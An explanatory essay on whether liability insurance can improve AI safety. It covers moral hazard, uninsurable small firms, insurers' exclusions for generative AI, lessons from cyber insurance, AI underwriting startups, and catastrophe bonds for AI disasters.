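Companies that face lawsuits buy insurance, so an insurer may end up paying for the harm. Insurance can improve safety if the insurer charges careful companies less. In the opening example, an insurer that set premiums exactly equal to expected damages would charge $1 million a year to a company that took no precautions and $400,000 to one that took moderate precautions. The company would save $600,000 in premiums by spending $300,000 on moderate precautions, so it would take them.

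If the insurer cannot tell careful companies from careless ones, it has to charge them the same. A company then saves nothing on its premium by being careful, and full insurance removes the incentive to be careful that liability gave it. A company with $6 million of assets would take moderate precautions under strict liability if it were uninsured, but it takes none with full cover at a fixed price.

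Companies that cannot pay for the harm they might do also have little reason to buy enough liability insurance. Shavell gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. Seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would go toward losses this person would never have had to pay. Governments can respond by making insurance compulsory, as most do for drivers, or by requiring a minimum amount of assets. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem*, Shavell (2005) found that both can improve safety but may also keep small firms with worthwhile products out of the market. Compulsory insurance works well when insurers can observe how careful a firm is, but it can weaken the firm's incentive to be careful when they can't.

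So far, many insurers have preferred not to cover AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI for use from January 2026. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance research group, that applied the industry's nine usual tests of insurability to generative AI. It failed three and nearly failed five more. The most basic problem was that insurers can't see which models a customer uses, what it uses them for, or whether its claimed safeguards exist.

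An insurance exclusion is not always bad for safety, because a rich company without insurance has to pay for its own accidents and so has a strong reason to prevent them. But one that is small may go bankrupt and leave its victims without compensation.

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, expect insurers to do little for AI safety even if they return, because they did little for computer security. In 2002 California passed the first American law requiring companies to report data breaches. Customers who learned that hackers had stolen their data began to sue, and companies bought insurance against the cost. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the market for this insurance. It hoped that insurers would use claims to learn which defences worked and offer discounts to companies that used them, as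 they do for sprinklers and smoke detectors.

The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff say that insurers mostly did not give the discounts. Insurers sent customers long questionnaires and then set most prices by revenue and industry. A company could truthfully answer that it encrypted its data even if it did so badly. Attackers changed their methods, so last year's claims were a poor guide to next year's. A wave of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 took insurers by surprise. Insurers also had a reason not to investigate incidents too closely, because customers' opponents in court might obtain the reports.

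Schwarcz and Wolff think AI will be harder still. Models change quickly, companies have little reason to report their failures, and few insurers employ people who could test a model. Many businesses also depend on the same few models, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. They recommend that governments require audits, tests and incident reports now. Congress required operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks in 2022, twenty years after California's law.

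Others view cyber insurance more favorably. Tech Policy Press credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, a standard precaution. Tomei and colleagues say that insurers reduce premiums for companies with good security and refuse to cover some with poor security. They also say that rising premiums led owners of commercial property in disaster-prone areas to install new roofs. The two views of cyber insurance are compatible, because insurers seem to improve safety when it depends on something that is easy to check. An insurer can easily find out whether a building has a new roof, and fairly easily whether a company uses multi-factor authentication, but not whether its engineers have configured a network well.

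Several startups are trying to make AI easier to check. LawAI published a response to Schwarcz and Wolff by an employee of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the firm behind the AIUC-1 standard for agents. The writer lists AIUC, Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch among the companies competing to help insurers price AI risk or to offer dedicated cover. The writer's employer profits if this market grows, but the writer does consider whether outside verification will become a formality.

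Insurers of AI could have one advantage over insurers of computer networks, which differ from company to company. Thousands of companies use the same AI model, so an insurer that tests it once learns something about all of them. The insurer can also repeat the test on a new version before agreeing to cover it. Testing would help most with frequent failures, such as a customer service agent that promises unauthorized refunds. A few insurers already sell policies that pay out if a model performs worse than promised, but Schwarcz and Wolff point out that these are narrow and don't address the dangers that most concern people who write about AI safety. Testing also doesn't prevent thousands of companies that use the same model from making claims on the same day.

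For the largest losses, AI Frontiers proposes catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. An AI developer might raise $500 million from investors and pay them extra interest every year. If a disaster defined in the bond occurred, the investors' money would go to the victims. If investors thought the chance of that was 2% a year, they would want at least $10 million a year in extra interest. If the developer persuaded them that it had halved the chance, it would save $5 million a year. Investors can set a price without knowing one another's methods, but they need to know something about the developer's safeguards, and they have less experience of AI disasters than of hurricanes.

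The bond also needs a definition of disaster that nobody can dispute. For an earthquake, the contract can name a magnitude and a place. Tomei and colleagues warn that such triggers may not match the losses, and cite the 2024 failure of CrowdStrike's security software, which shut down computers around the world. An AI disaster would be at least as hard to define in advance. Even if the bond paid out as intended, it would cover only the sum that investors had put in, which might be a small part of the harm from a developer's worst accident.
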